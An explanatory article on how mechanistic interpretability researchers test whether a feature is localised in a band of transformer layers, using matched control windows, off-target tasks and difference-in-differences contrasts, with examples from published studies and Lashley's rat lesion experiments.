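# Testing whether a feature lives in a band of layers: matched control windows in neural networks

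## What does it mean to say that a feature lives in a band of layers?

A localisation claim is the claim that a feature or function depends on one part of a neural network more than on the other parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what trained networks do by examining their internal workings, make such claims about single neurons, attention heads and, very often, runs of consecutive layers. Their evidence usually comes from interventions, in which they alter the network's internal state in those layers and record how its output changes. To check that evidence with a matched control window, researchers repeat the intervention on an equally long run of layers elsewhere in the same network and compare the two effects.

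Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, whose several heads carry information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that, leaving out the traffic between positions,

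h′ = h + f(h),

where h is the vector that enters the layer, f is what the layer computes and h′ is the vector that leaves. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes this architecture as a stack of blocks that read and write a shared stream, and the usual name for the shared vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

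What an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) point out in *Encoded Early, Used Late* that a feature written early can therefore stay readable in later layers even when none of them use it. This is much of the reason it is hard to say where a feature is.

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a bracket still being open. Most work on layer bands assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. This direction is a unit vector d whose dot product h·d with the stream's activation vector h is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. Some features need several directions or a nonlinear representation. Researchers commonly find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the stream at a single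 layer.

Some bands cover three layers, and others cover most of the network. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines a "workspace band" between the early layers, whose contents still follow the input tokens closely, and the late layers, which prepare the next token. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, this band runs from layer 6 to layer 44.

### The interventions

Ablation removes something and leaves the rest of the network running. Its crudest form sets a component's output to zero. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) does this to attention heads at every token position and measures how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. But the component may never output zero in normal operation, in which case later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output, which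 removes whatever varies between inputs and keeps the constant part. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, builds its evaluations on swaps of this kind and cites the argument that they only give the component values it would actually take.

A narrower ablation removes one direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

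h′ = h − (h·d)d.

The coordinate along d is now zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that governs which language a model writes in, instead sets the coordinate to its average value with h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d, where μ is the average activation.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The operation is the same as in resample ablation, but the researcher chooses a donor prompt in which the feature differs, then checks whether the output follows the donor. Mueller and colleagues note that some authors also use "activation patching" for replacement with zeros or noise. Steering adds a vector to the activation and needs no donor run. *Steering the Language Axis* writes it as h′ = h + αΔd, where Δ is the average distance along d between the source language and the target language, and α is a strength multiplier. A researcher can apply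 any of these interventions at one layer or at every layer of a band.

### Five claims in one verb

Suppose a paper reports that sentiment lives in layers 12 to 15 of a 32-layer model. The sentence could mean any of the following.

1. A probe can read sentiment from the residual stream in layers 12 to 15 (decodability).
2. An intervention on those layers changes how the model handles sentiment (effect).
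3. The model cannot handle sentiment without what those layers hold (necessity).
4. Those layers matter more for sentiment than other runs of four layers do (priority).
5. They matter for sentiment in particular, and not for everything the model does (specificity).

Decodability is the easiest to show and the least informative about location. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished two kinds of task with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model of text and images. Yet interventions along a related direction had their largest single-layer effect at layer 5. The paper's explanation is that any sufficiently expressive probe can separate those tasks at any depth. A weaker probe, restricted to the intervention direction, narrowed the range to layers 0 to 15 but still did not single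 out layer 5.

An effect from intervening on a band is better evidence, since it shows that something downstream responds to the change, but it does not show that the band differs from others. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) intervened on layers 3 to 5 of a 12-layer language model, then checked that choice by applying the same patch to each of the four three-layer bands in a separately trained model of the same size. The patch raised the logit difference, the gap between the scores of two candidate answers, by 0.447 in layers 0 to 2, 0.388 in layers 3 to 5, 0.443 in layers 6 to 8 and 0.133 in layers 9 to 11. If only layers 3 to 5 had been tested, a reader could easily have concluded from the real effect there that the feature was located in those layers. A clearly identified location also does not guarantee a large effect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traced sign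 errors in mathematics to specific late layers in each of five models, but the same intervention at those layers steered from 4% to 93% of cases.

Ablating a feature often does not test whether the model needs the information that the feature carries. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) took small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string so far holds an odd or even number of ones, removed the direction that a probe had found, and trained a fresh probe on what remained. The fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. This can happen if, for example, the stream holds the same bit twice, h = (y, y), and the original probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the bit without loss. Whether the model's performance collapses depends only on which copy the later layers read, so neither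 a large drop nor a drop near zero proves whether the model needed the information.

Jiang then deleted probe directions one by one, stopping when no linear probe beat chance or after 100 deletions. On parity and a related task, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random sets of the same size removed under 4%. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises a further complication called self-repair, in which later components of a language model partly restore the output after researchers ablate an early one.

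Saying that one band has priority over the others requires a threshold for how large the difference must be. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an unusually explicit one. It applies a helpful intervention to each third of a model's layers separately, and calls the response localised if one third recovers at least half of the gain from intervening on all layers while each of the others recovers less than a quarter. If no third reaches half, it calls the response distributed. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the thirds gained 39.4, 7.2 and 0.2 points, against 44.2 for all layers together, so the response is localised. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they gained 43.7, 4.3 and 0.5, against 89.3. This response counts as distributed because the first third fell about one point short of half, although it produced nearly all of the summed gain from the three thirds. The paper also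 warns that its labels describe the response to the intervention and do not show where the unmodified model goes wrong.

Testing for specificity requires measuring the effect on a second task. Quirke defines the selectivity of an attention head as the damage its removal does to the target task minus the worst damage it does to any other task. For prompts about clock times in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five selected heads lowered log-probability by 1.875 nats (natural-logarithm units) on the target task and by at most 0.486 on the control tasks. Heads can have priority even when their specificity is in doubt. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five heads of GPT-2 that mattered most for a copying task and tested them on examples that had not been used to choose them. Ablating these heads had a far larger effect than ablating randomly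 drawn heads, and a larger effect than ablating other heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for both comparisons). The evidence that they mattered for copying in particular was weak (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

A matched-window test addresses priority. Once an intervention has shown an effect in the band, researchers repeat it in other windows to see whether the effect is as large there. If they also measure an off-target task in every window, the comparison provides evidence about specificity too. The test does not address decodability, and its evidence on necessity can be no better than the intervention it repeats, because an ablation that leaves the feature readable in the band may well leave it readable in the control windows.

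### Where a feature is readable and where it acts

The layer where a probe is most accurate can be far from where a feature lives, so training a probe at every layer can't replace interventions. Okamoto and Sarti show this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, which they had play both speakers in 28 research-planning dialogues. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated a credential, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise from how the partner wrote. Among probes at every fourth layer, the one at layer 8 predicted the partner's expertise best, with an accuracy of 0.79 where chance is 0.25. By layer 40, accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

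The authors then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise, added the difference between the two activations at a chosen layer, and measured how far a readout at the last layer moved from the one dialogue towards the other:

E = (patched − target) / (source − target).

An E of 1 means the patch carried through completely. At layer 8, where the probe did best, E was 0.01. It reached 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40 onward, while a random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise. Some of that rise is due to the method, because a patch at the readout layer must score about 1, and later patches have fewer layers after them that could overwrite them. The near-zero value at layer 8 is more reliable than the rise, though it comes from one model and a small synthetic corpus.

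Jiang found a gap in the other direction in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe peaked at layer 11, the final layer, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, lowering accuracy by 30.2 points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the probe peaked at layer 22 and the damage at layer 9. The size of the damage varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 19.0 points at layer 7), and Jiang argues that it measures fragility, not necessity. Still, the effect peaked below the probe in these models and appeared above it in Llama, so no simple rule can convert one location into the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between probing and causal effect in vision transformers trained to count objects. Probes read the count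 accurately from some final-layer tokens, although replacing those tokens no longer affects the answer. Some middle-layer tokens flip the answer when patched, even though probes recover little from them.

A band chosen because a probe's accuracy peaks there may therefore be the wrong one, and its control windows may include the layers where the feature has its causal effect.

### No agreed protocol, and several names

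Nobody has settled how to validate a claim of this kind. Quirke observes that the usual combination of probes, patching and ablation "has no community-agreed validation protocol", and Mueller and colleagues found the metrics for circuits (the sets of connected components that carry out a task) largely unstandardised. Their benchmark has one track for circuits and one for single variables inside a model, but neither scores bands of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives an example of the consequences, in which two peer-reviewed studies of the same mechanism reached contradictory conclusions. *Position* (2026) reports a more basic problem, that papers make causal claims without a section stating the assumptions those claims need,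 although its audit was small and relied on abstracts and metadata for most papers.

Control windows are one part of the missing protocol. A control window is a run of layers outside the claimed band, in the same network and of the same width. It receives the same intervention as the band. Damage to almost any part of a network can lower its performance, so the effect of intervening on the band needs to be compared with the effect of intervening on control windows. If the effect is as large in the windows, the effect in the band may be real, but it doesn't support the claim that the feature is located there. Some bands are too wide for this comparison. The workspace band of Gemma-3-12B takes up 39 of 48 layers, so no window of equal width fits outside it.

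The design has no settled name. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing the layer at which to extract a concept's direction, calls it a random-window null. If a randomly chosen window of the same width does just as well, the choice of layer does not explain the result. Another name for the design is "depth-matched control". The "in-band minus out-of-band gap" is the difference between the effect inside the band and the effect outside it.

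The term "layer-matched control" needs more care, because two studies use it for a control that holds the layer fixed and varies the component, whereas a control window varies the layer. Huang's layer-matched controls are other heads in the same layers. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses a layer-matched control to attribute an effect to the selected heads and not to their depth. The "size-matched nulls" in the MambaVision study also keep the ablation's position, along with its magnitude, and scramble only its relation to what the block computed.

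## Why is a large effect in the band not enough?

Suppose a researcher zeroes everything that layers 12 to 15 of a 32-layer model add to the residual stream, and the model's accuracy on a sentiment task falls from 90% to 55%. We would expect this drop if those layers handled sentiment, but we would also expect it in at least four other situations. Zeroing four layers elsewhere should have different effects in these situations.

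### Four other explanations

A large drop in the sentiment score may only mean that the ablation damaged the model in general. The model learned its task with all 32 layers in place, so zeroing any four of them is likely to hurt its performance on everything, including sentiment. In that case, zeroing layers 4 to 7 or 20 to 23 should lower the score roughly as much as zeroing the band does, and a similar drop in even one of these control windows is enough to suspect general damage. The drops will match only roughly, because networks tolerate damage better at some depths than at others. A window can also look harmless to remove because later layers compensate for the loss.

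The drop could also come from the unfamiliar activations that zeroing can pass on to later layers. Zeroing an equal window elsewhere should cause the same kind of drop, but its size will depend on how far zero is from what the layers in that window normally write. A band that writes large updates could therefore show a larger drop than its controls even if it has nothing to do with sentiment. Changing the ablation tests for this better than changing the window. If the researcher uses resample ablation instead, with a donor text of the opposite sentiment, a drop that came only from unfamiliar activations should mostly disappear.

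The drop may also come from one fragile layer. If layer 13 alone produces it, every four-layer window that contains layer 13 (10 to 13, 11 to 14, 12 to 15 and 13 to 16) will show the full effect. Control windows that don't overlap the band will show none, so the comparison will favour the band even though three of its four layers contribute nothing. Zeroing the layers one at a time would show whether a single layer is responsible.

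Finally, the band may be a channel that many kinds of information pass through, including sentiment. If a layer computes h′ = h + f(h), setting f(h) to zero removes only what the layer adds and lets h through. Setting h′ to zero also erases everything earlier layers contributed, so any window at any depth would look essential for any task. Real bottlenecks are harder to detect. For example, most later computation may depend on how the first layers process the tokens, or on a few middle layers that carry information to the last token position. Ablating windows of the same size elsewhere would then do less harm, and the band would pass the comparison. To detect a bottleneck, the researcher needs to test a task unrelated to sentiment, because performance on that task should fall too.

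In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) name two of these explanations, damage to one critical layer and general disruption, and designed their study to guard against both. In six multilingual language models, they scored each weight by multiplying its size by the gradients it accumulated during fine-tuning. They zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest combined scores for English, Chinese and French, taking 1% from each component of every layer to avoid concentrating the damage in one layer. They then measured how well the models' last-layer activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60.32% on average. They compared this result with a random ablation to control for general disruption.

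The random ablation is a weaker control than it looks. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the selected weights raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, worse than if the model gave every token an equal chance. A model this damaged should predict brain activity badly whatever the selected weights were for, and a random ablation can rule out general damage as the explanation only if it damages the model equally. Since the scoring favours large weights, removing a random 1% probably did much less harm. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not fully resolve the problem and suggest comparing ablations that degrade language modelling equally.

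### Lashley's rats

Brain researchers have faced the same problem. In his 1929 experiments, the psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of the cortex from rats and counted their errors as they learned a maze. A researcher who damaged only the visual cortex would have found many more errors than in healthy rats, and might have concluded that maze learning happens there. Lashley damaged all parts of the cortex across his rats, and found that the number of errors correlated with the amount of tissue destroyed. The correlation was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 with three, and 0.30 with one.

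In 1933, Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, reported a larger series of 127 operated and 60 healthy rats. In a maze that all the groups ran, healthy rats averaged 33 errors. Rats missing less than 10% of their cortex averaged 53, those missing 20 to 29% averaged 293, and those missing 40 to 49% averaged 964, although this last group was small. The curve that the authors fitted to the data was

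E = 38.39 · e^(0.0698L),

where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double with roughly every further 10% of cortex.

Lashley and Wiley also compared lesions of equal size in different places, as one does with control windows in a neural network. They picked out rats with damage mostly in the motor, somatosensory, auditory or visual area, averaging about 16% of the cortex in each group. Based on the individual records in their tables, the motor group averaged about 154 errors, the somatosensory group 175, the auditory group 92 and the visual group 216. All four averages are well above the 33 errors of healthy rats, so an experiment on any one area would have seemed to locate maze learning there. The largest average is a little over twice the smallest, and individual rats varied widely (from 5 to 275 errors in the auditory group alone).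 Errors rose far more with the size of the damage, about eighteenfold between rats missing less than 10% of their cortex and rats missing 40 to 49%.

The location of the damage also mattered, however. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reexamined Lashley's 1929 data on rats that had learned the maze before surgery. Five rats had lost 9.7 to 11.0% of their cortex, all of it in the parieto-occipital region, and they made significantly more errors afterwards (p = 0.008). Among rats missing 11.6 to 14.9%, those with damage in that region also got worse, while four rats with little or no damage there showed no significant change, though four are too few to prove that a lesion is harmless. The amount of damage clearly mattered too, since lesions of under 5% in the parieto-occipital region had no effect. Thomas makes a reasonable case that Lashley relied on the broad trend in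 his data and missed a difference between locations that appears when the rats are grouped more finely.

Not every ability behaved like maze learning. Summarizing earlier studies, Lashley and Wiley found no sign that more extensive damage led to greater loss of visual acuity and pattern vision, and they describe some functions as depending on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way. Comparing lesions could therefore locate a function that depended on one area.

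### Edits that work almost anywhere

General damage is a poor explanation when an intervention produces a specific new behaviour, such as generating text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many researchers have therefore treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place in the network.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-J, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion parameters. They started from causal tracing, an existing method that adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers. The more of the answer's lost probability this recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are assumed to hold. On average, the largest effects appeared in fairly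 early layers. The editing method ROME, which overwrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in a feed-forward network, therefore used layer 6 by default.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually, restoring five layers at a time, and tried edits at nine layers. Many facts traced to layers far from layer 6, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing showed where to edit, an edit at a given layer should have worked best for the facts that traced most strongly to it. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

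ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% figure does not mean that most layers differed greatly. Much of the variance presumably comes from the last layer, and there was little difference among the others for tracing to predict. For localisation, it matters more that the same edit worked at almost every tested layer.

The researchers then changed the editing task step by step to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer to the same noised prompt that tracing uses. Tracing helped here, but added only about 3 percentage points to the variance explained.

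These experiments cover short factual prompts in two models that are now old. They show that a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact, but they do not show that the tracing results were wrong. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where the model carries information during a normal run, while editing finds where a change can override that information. For example, a late layer can add a vector to the residual stream that outweighs what an earlier layer wrote. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

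Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a related doubt in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They took a procedure for finding the few neurons that supposedly store a fact, such as the capital of Canada, and applied it to grammar. In the language model BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the output probabilities, but such edits seldom changed which word the model preferred. If the procedure works as well for grammatical number as for facts, its success with facts is weak evidence that the neurons it finds store knowledge in particular.

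Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared a supposed location of truthfulness with random ones. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. Probes select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adding a "truthful" direction to those outputs was already known to make the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads and scored the answers on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Editing the heads chosen by the probes gave far higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

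This looks like exactly the control that a localisation claim needs. But the method computes the truthful direction from the same activations that the probes use. In a head where the probe does badly, the estimated direction may be mostly noise, so the edit is a poor one and its failure tells us little about the head. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. In each layer, the edit has the form

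r′ = r + ⟨a, o⟩ Σ W_h b_h,

where r is the residual stream after the unedited layer, o is the combined output of the layer's heads, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training chooses the vectors a and b_h to make truthful answers more probable relative to false ones, and b_h stays at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

With trained edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as an edit with no restriction on heads. The random sets often did too, including some that had no effect under the original method. The researchers then trained edits for 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these were as effective as the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy.

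The result undermines the inference from "an edit here makes the model truthful" to "truthfulness is here", because the same reasoning would put truthfulness in several unrelated places. Location still mattered, since most of the 24 single heads fell short and the probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. A trained edit can also add a behaviour that the location previously had no part in, so its success is weak evidence about how the unedited model produces truthful answers. The single-head edits were only partly local, because each wrote to the stream through one head but its factor ⟨a, o⟩ could draw on all 32 heads in the layer.

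In the ICLR Blogposts version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch say the strictest standard for localization would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary. They allow that useful weaker standards may exist, but they can't see any that a location could meet if it did no better than a random one. This is a strong argument for control windows. Their experiment also shows that a control can fail because the intervention is poorly suited to it. If a researcher finds a direction in layers 12 to 15 and adds it unchanged to layers 20 to 23, a weak effect there may mean only that the later layers represent the feature along another direction.

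### Beating random heads does not establish specificity

Huang's audit of head ablations in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, starts with a more basic problem in existing code. The code zeroed a head by zeroing a slice of the attention block's output. By that point, the output projection matrix has already mixed the layer's 12 heads, so each slice can contain contributions from all of them. The correct ablation zeroes the head's own slice before the projection.

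Across all 144 heads, the effects of the two ablations were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a related six-layer model (r = 0.001). The wrong version runs without error and produces a plausible-looking ranking, so a researcher could easily miss the mistake. Work on bands of layers carries a similar risk, because code that mistakenly zeroes h′ instead of f(h) also runs without error.

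Accuracy was also a poor metric for comparing the tasks. Huang's target task was copying, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The off-target task was simple addition. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of the additions. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so if Huang had relied on accuracy, any damage to copying would have looked specific to copying. Accuracy near 100% can also hide damage, because a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which could still fall in both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition.

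Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. The ranking of heads was nearly the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974). On the held-out examples, ablating one of the selected heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. No set in either group reached 0.412, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 draws can give.

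| Average loss of log-probability in GPT-2 small, in nats | Five selected heads | Random heads | Other heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, held-out examples | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.011 | – |

This is good evidence of priority, but not of specificity. To test for specificity, Huang subtracted the effect on addition from the effect on copying, which left 0.139 nats. Ablating these heads therefore also had an effect of about 0.273 nats on addition, two-thirds of the effect on copying. Random sets of heads averaged 0.011 on the same measure, but they varied so much that 0.139 was not clearly unusual (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a larger rerun with 500 examples per task. In that rerun, the selected heads again had a larger effect than both sets of controls, but the difference between copying and addition shrank to 0.056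 nats (p = 0.274).

Comparing the heads on copying alone could not have revealed this, because zeroing a head that much of the network depends on will do more harm than zeroing random heads on almost any task. Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, which supply input to everything above them. This is consistent with the channel explanation, although Huang did not test it. The unusual activations that zeroing creates may also contribute to the effect. Zeroing random heads did little harm on average, so zeroing alone does not explain it, but zeroing a head whose normal output is far from zero would be more disruptive. Huang did not repeat the test with mean or resample ablation.

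The specificity test has weaknesses. Its only off-target task was addition, which GPT-2 small cannot do. A log-probability of −7.44 is a probability below 0.1%, and a drop of a quarter of a nat from there may not mean the same as an equal drop on a task the model does well. In DistilGPT2, the same procedure found specificity, with a difference of 0.492 nats against 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). The negative result therefore applies to five heads in one model, and a better off-target task might change it.

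To claim that a band of layers handles sentiment in particular, a researcher has to show that the gap between the effect on sentiment and the effect on an unrelated task is larger in the band than in the control windows.

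## How is a test with matched control windows carried out?

A matched-window test needs one intervention, two tasks and at least two windows, one of which is the claimed band. The final calculation is simple subtraction, but the decisions before it are harder, because a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can often find a band and controls that fit the claim. No standard procedure exists, but practices from several studies can be combined into seven steps.

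1. Fix the band, its width w and the prediction, including how far the band must exceed the controls for the claim to pass. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, chose each model's band on a development split and committed the choice to a file before that model's test runs. For one model the declared threshold selected no layers, so the researchers relaxed it, again before testing. *When Skills Fail to Compose* required its search over layer bands to succeed in three of five cases, and it succeeded in one. Without the requirement, a reader might have taken that one case as a finding.

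2. Choose a graded measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, instead of accuracy. For patching, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and advise against plain probability. In one of their tests, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching. No patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and this hid an attention head that works against the right answer.

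3. Choose the intervention and check the code. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, to see whether the findings depended on the method. Huang ran automatic checks before each experiment, to confirm that the ablation zeroed only the requested head and that removing it restored the original output exactly. For a band, the equivalent check is that each layer's update f(h) disappears while the incoming stream h passes through unchanged.

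4. List the admissible control windows. In a network of L layers, a window that starts at layer s is W = {s, s + 1, …, s + w − 1}, and s can run from 0 to L − w. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this definition for a vision-language model that reads bar charts. The researcher strikes out every window that overlaps the band, then decides whether to exclude the first layers too. When *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six layers at random, a draw that included layer 0 raised perplexity to 204,370, while the draws without it averaged about 350. It is reasonable to exclude such a layer, provided the researcher does so before seeing any results. If the claimed band itself contains layer 0, no control can match it.

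5. Run the same intervention on every window, altering all w layers together. Huang could score random sets of heads at no extra cost, by averaging effects already measured one head at a time. That shortcut doesn't work for windows, because the joint effect of several layers is not the sum of their separate effects. The cost can be considerable. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tested 30 random windows in each of six models and 50 in each of seven others, but did not extend the test to all 29 of its models. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model towards a chosen language, slides its edit across depth while holding fixed either the number of edited layers or the total size of the edit. These are different ways to match, since equal widths do not guarantee equal doses.

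6. Measure the target task and the off-target task in every window, including the controls. With several off-target tasks, a cautious choice is Quirke's, which counts only the one that suffers most.

7. Compare the band with the controls on held-out data. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) split its problems in half at random 5,000 times, chose a band on one half and measured on the other how much more often patches recovered the answer inside the band than outside. The gap was 32.6, 45.1 and 17.7 percentage points in three settings. In a fourth, only 25.1% of the splits produced a band at all, and its held-out gap was negative.

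### The quantities

Let T be the average log-probability of the right answer on the target task in the unmodified model, and T(W) the same average when the researcher intervenes on window W. Let O and O(W) be the corresponding averages for the off-target task. Then

E(W) = T − T(W) is the target loss,

D(W) = O − O(W) is the off-target loss, and

S(W) = E(W) − D(W) is the specificity of the intervention on W.

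All of these are in nats, and a positive loss means damage. A loss of 0.69 nats halves the probability of the right answer. Huang's comparison of copying with addition has the same form as S but uses a set of heads instead of a window.

The researcher then compares S(B), where B is the claimed band, with the controls C₁ to Cₙ in one of two ways:

Δ_mean = S(B) − [S(C₁) + … + S(Cₙ)] / n

Δ_max = S(B) − the largest of S(C₁), …, S(Cₙ)

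With a single control C they coincide, and the terms can be rearranged as

Δ = [E(B) − E(C)] − [D(B) − D(C)].

Economists call this form of the contrast a difference in differences. Intervening on the band may well damage performance on both tasks more than intervening on the control does, but the extra damage has to be greater on the target task.

Δ_mean compares the band with a typical control window, and Δ_max compares it with the control window that has the highest S. Δ_max fits a localisation claim better, because one other window with an S equal to the band's is enough to contradict such a claim. It is also the stricter measure, and it gets stricter as the researcher adds windows, since the largest of fifty noisy values is likely to be higher than the largest of two.

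A different weakness of Δ_mean is that a single extreme window can dominate it. Suppose intervening on a control window that contains layer 0 raises the loss by 8 nats on the target task and 12 on the off-target task. Its S is −4, which lowers the controls' average S and makes the band look better than it is. Reporting only Δ_mean would hide this, so a paper should also give E and D for every window.

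### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and a researcher claims that layers 12 to 19 handle the sentiment of film reviews. The target task is to say whether a review is positive or negative. The off-target task is to say whether the same review is about a comedy or a thriller, so both tasks use the same texts and have two possible answers. The control windows are layers 2 to 9 and 22 to 29. They leave out the model's first two and last two layers, as well as two layers on each side of the band in case its borders are slightly wrong. The researcher predicts that Δ_max will be at least 0.5 nats.

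| Window | Target loss E | Off-target loss D | S = E − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12–19 (claimed band) | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Layers 2–9 (control) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Layers 22–29 (control) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both controls have an S of 0.1, so Δ_mean and Δ_max are both 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 nats, and the claim passes. With only the target losses, a researcher might have concluded that sentiment was in both places or in neither, because intervening on layers 2 to 9 causes a loss of 1.6 nats on sentiment, almost as much as the 1.8 in the band. The off-target losses resolve this, because intervening on the early layers does nearly as much damage on the question about genre.

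If the band's off-target loss were 1.7 instead of 0.3 and everything else stayed the same, S(B) would fall to 1.8 − 1.7 = 0.1, both contrasts would fall to zero, and the claim would fail. Yet the band's target loss would still be 1.8 nats, the largest of the three and more than four times the loss in layers 22 to 29. A researcher who had measured only sentiment and used only the late control would have reported a clear success.

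Layers 12 to 19 may still carry sentiment even though the test failed. The intervention damaged something that both tasks need, but a band can do general work and also carry a particular feature. To test for sentiment more specifically, the researcher could try a narrower intervention in the same three windows, such as removing one direction from the residual stream instead of zeroing whole updates. Two controls are too few for a small p-value, though one can be enough to refute a claim.

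### When the two tasks have different scales

Subtracting D from E treats a nat lost on one task as equal to a nat lost on the other. This is roughly fair in the example, where the tasks share their texts and their number of answers. It is much less fair if the model picks the sentiment from its whole vocabulary and the genre from two options. Random guessing gives the right answer a log-probability of about −10.8 among 50,000 tokens and −0.69 between two options. Damage that reduced the model to guessing on both tasks would lower the right answer's log-probability by about ten nats on the first and little more than half a nat on the second, so S would be very large even though the intervention had no specificity.

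Comparing with control windows does not remove the problem. Suppose an intervention on W does only general damage, of size g(W), and the two tasks respond to it at different rates, so that E(W) = a·g(W) and D(W) = b·g(W). Then S(W) = (a − b)·g(W), and the contrast with a single control is

Δ = (a − b) · [g(B) − g(C)].

If the target task is more sensitive than the off-target task (a > b), the contrast is positive whenever the band is more fragile than the control. With a = 2, b = 0.5, g(B) = 1 and g(C) = 0.5, the target and off-target losses are 2.0 and 0.5 nats in the band, and 1.0 and 0.25 nats in the control. The contrast is 0.75 nats, even though the band has no special role in the target task. If the off-target task is more sensitive, the same difference in fragility can hide a real effect specific to the target task.

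One alternative is to divide each loss by the range of its task before subtracting:

s(W) = E(W)/R_T − D(W)/R_O.

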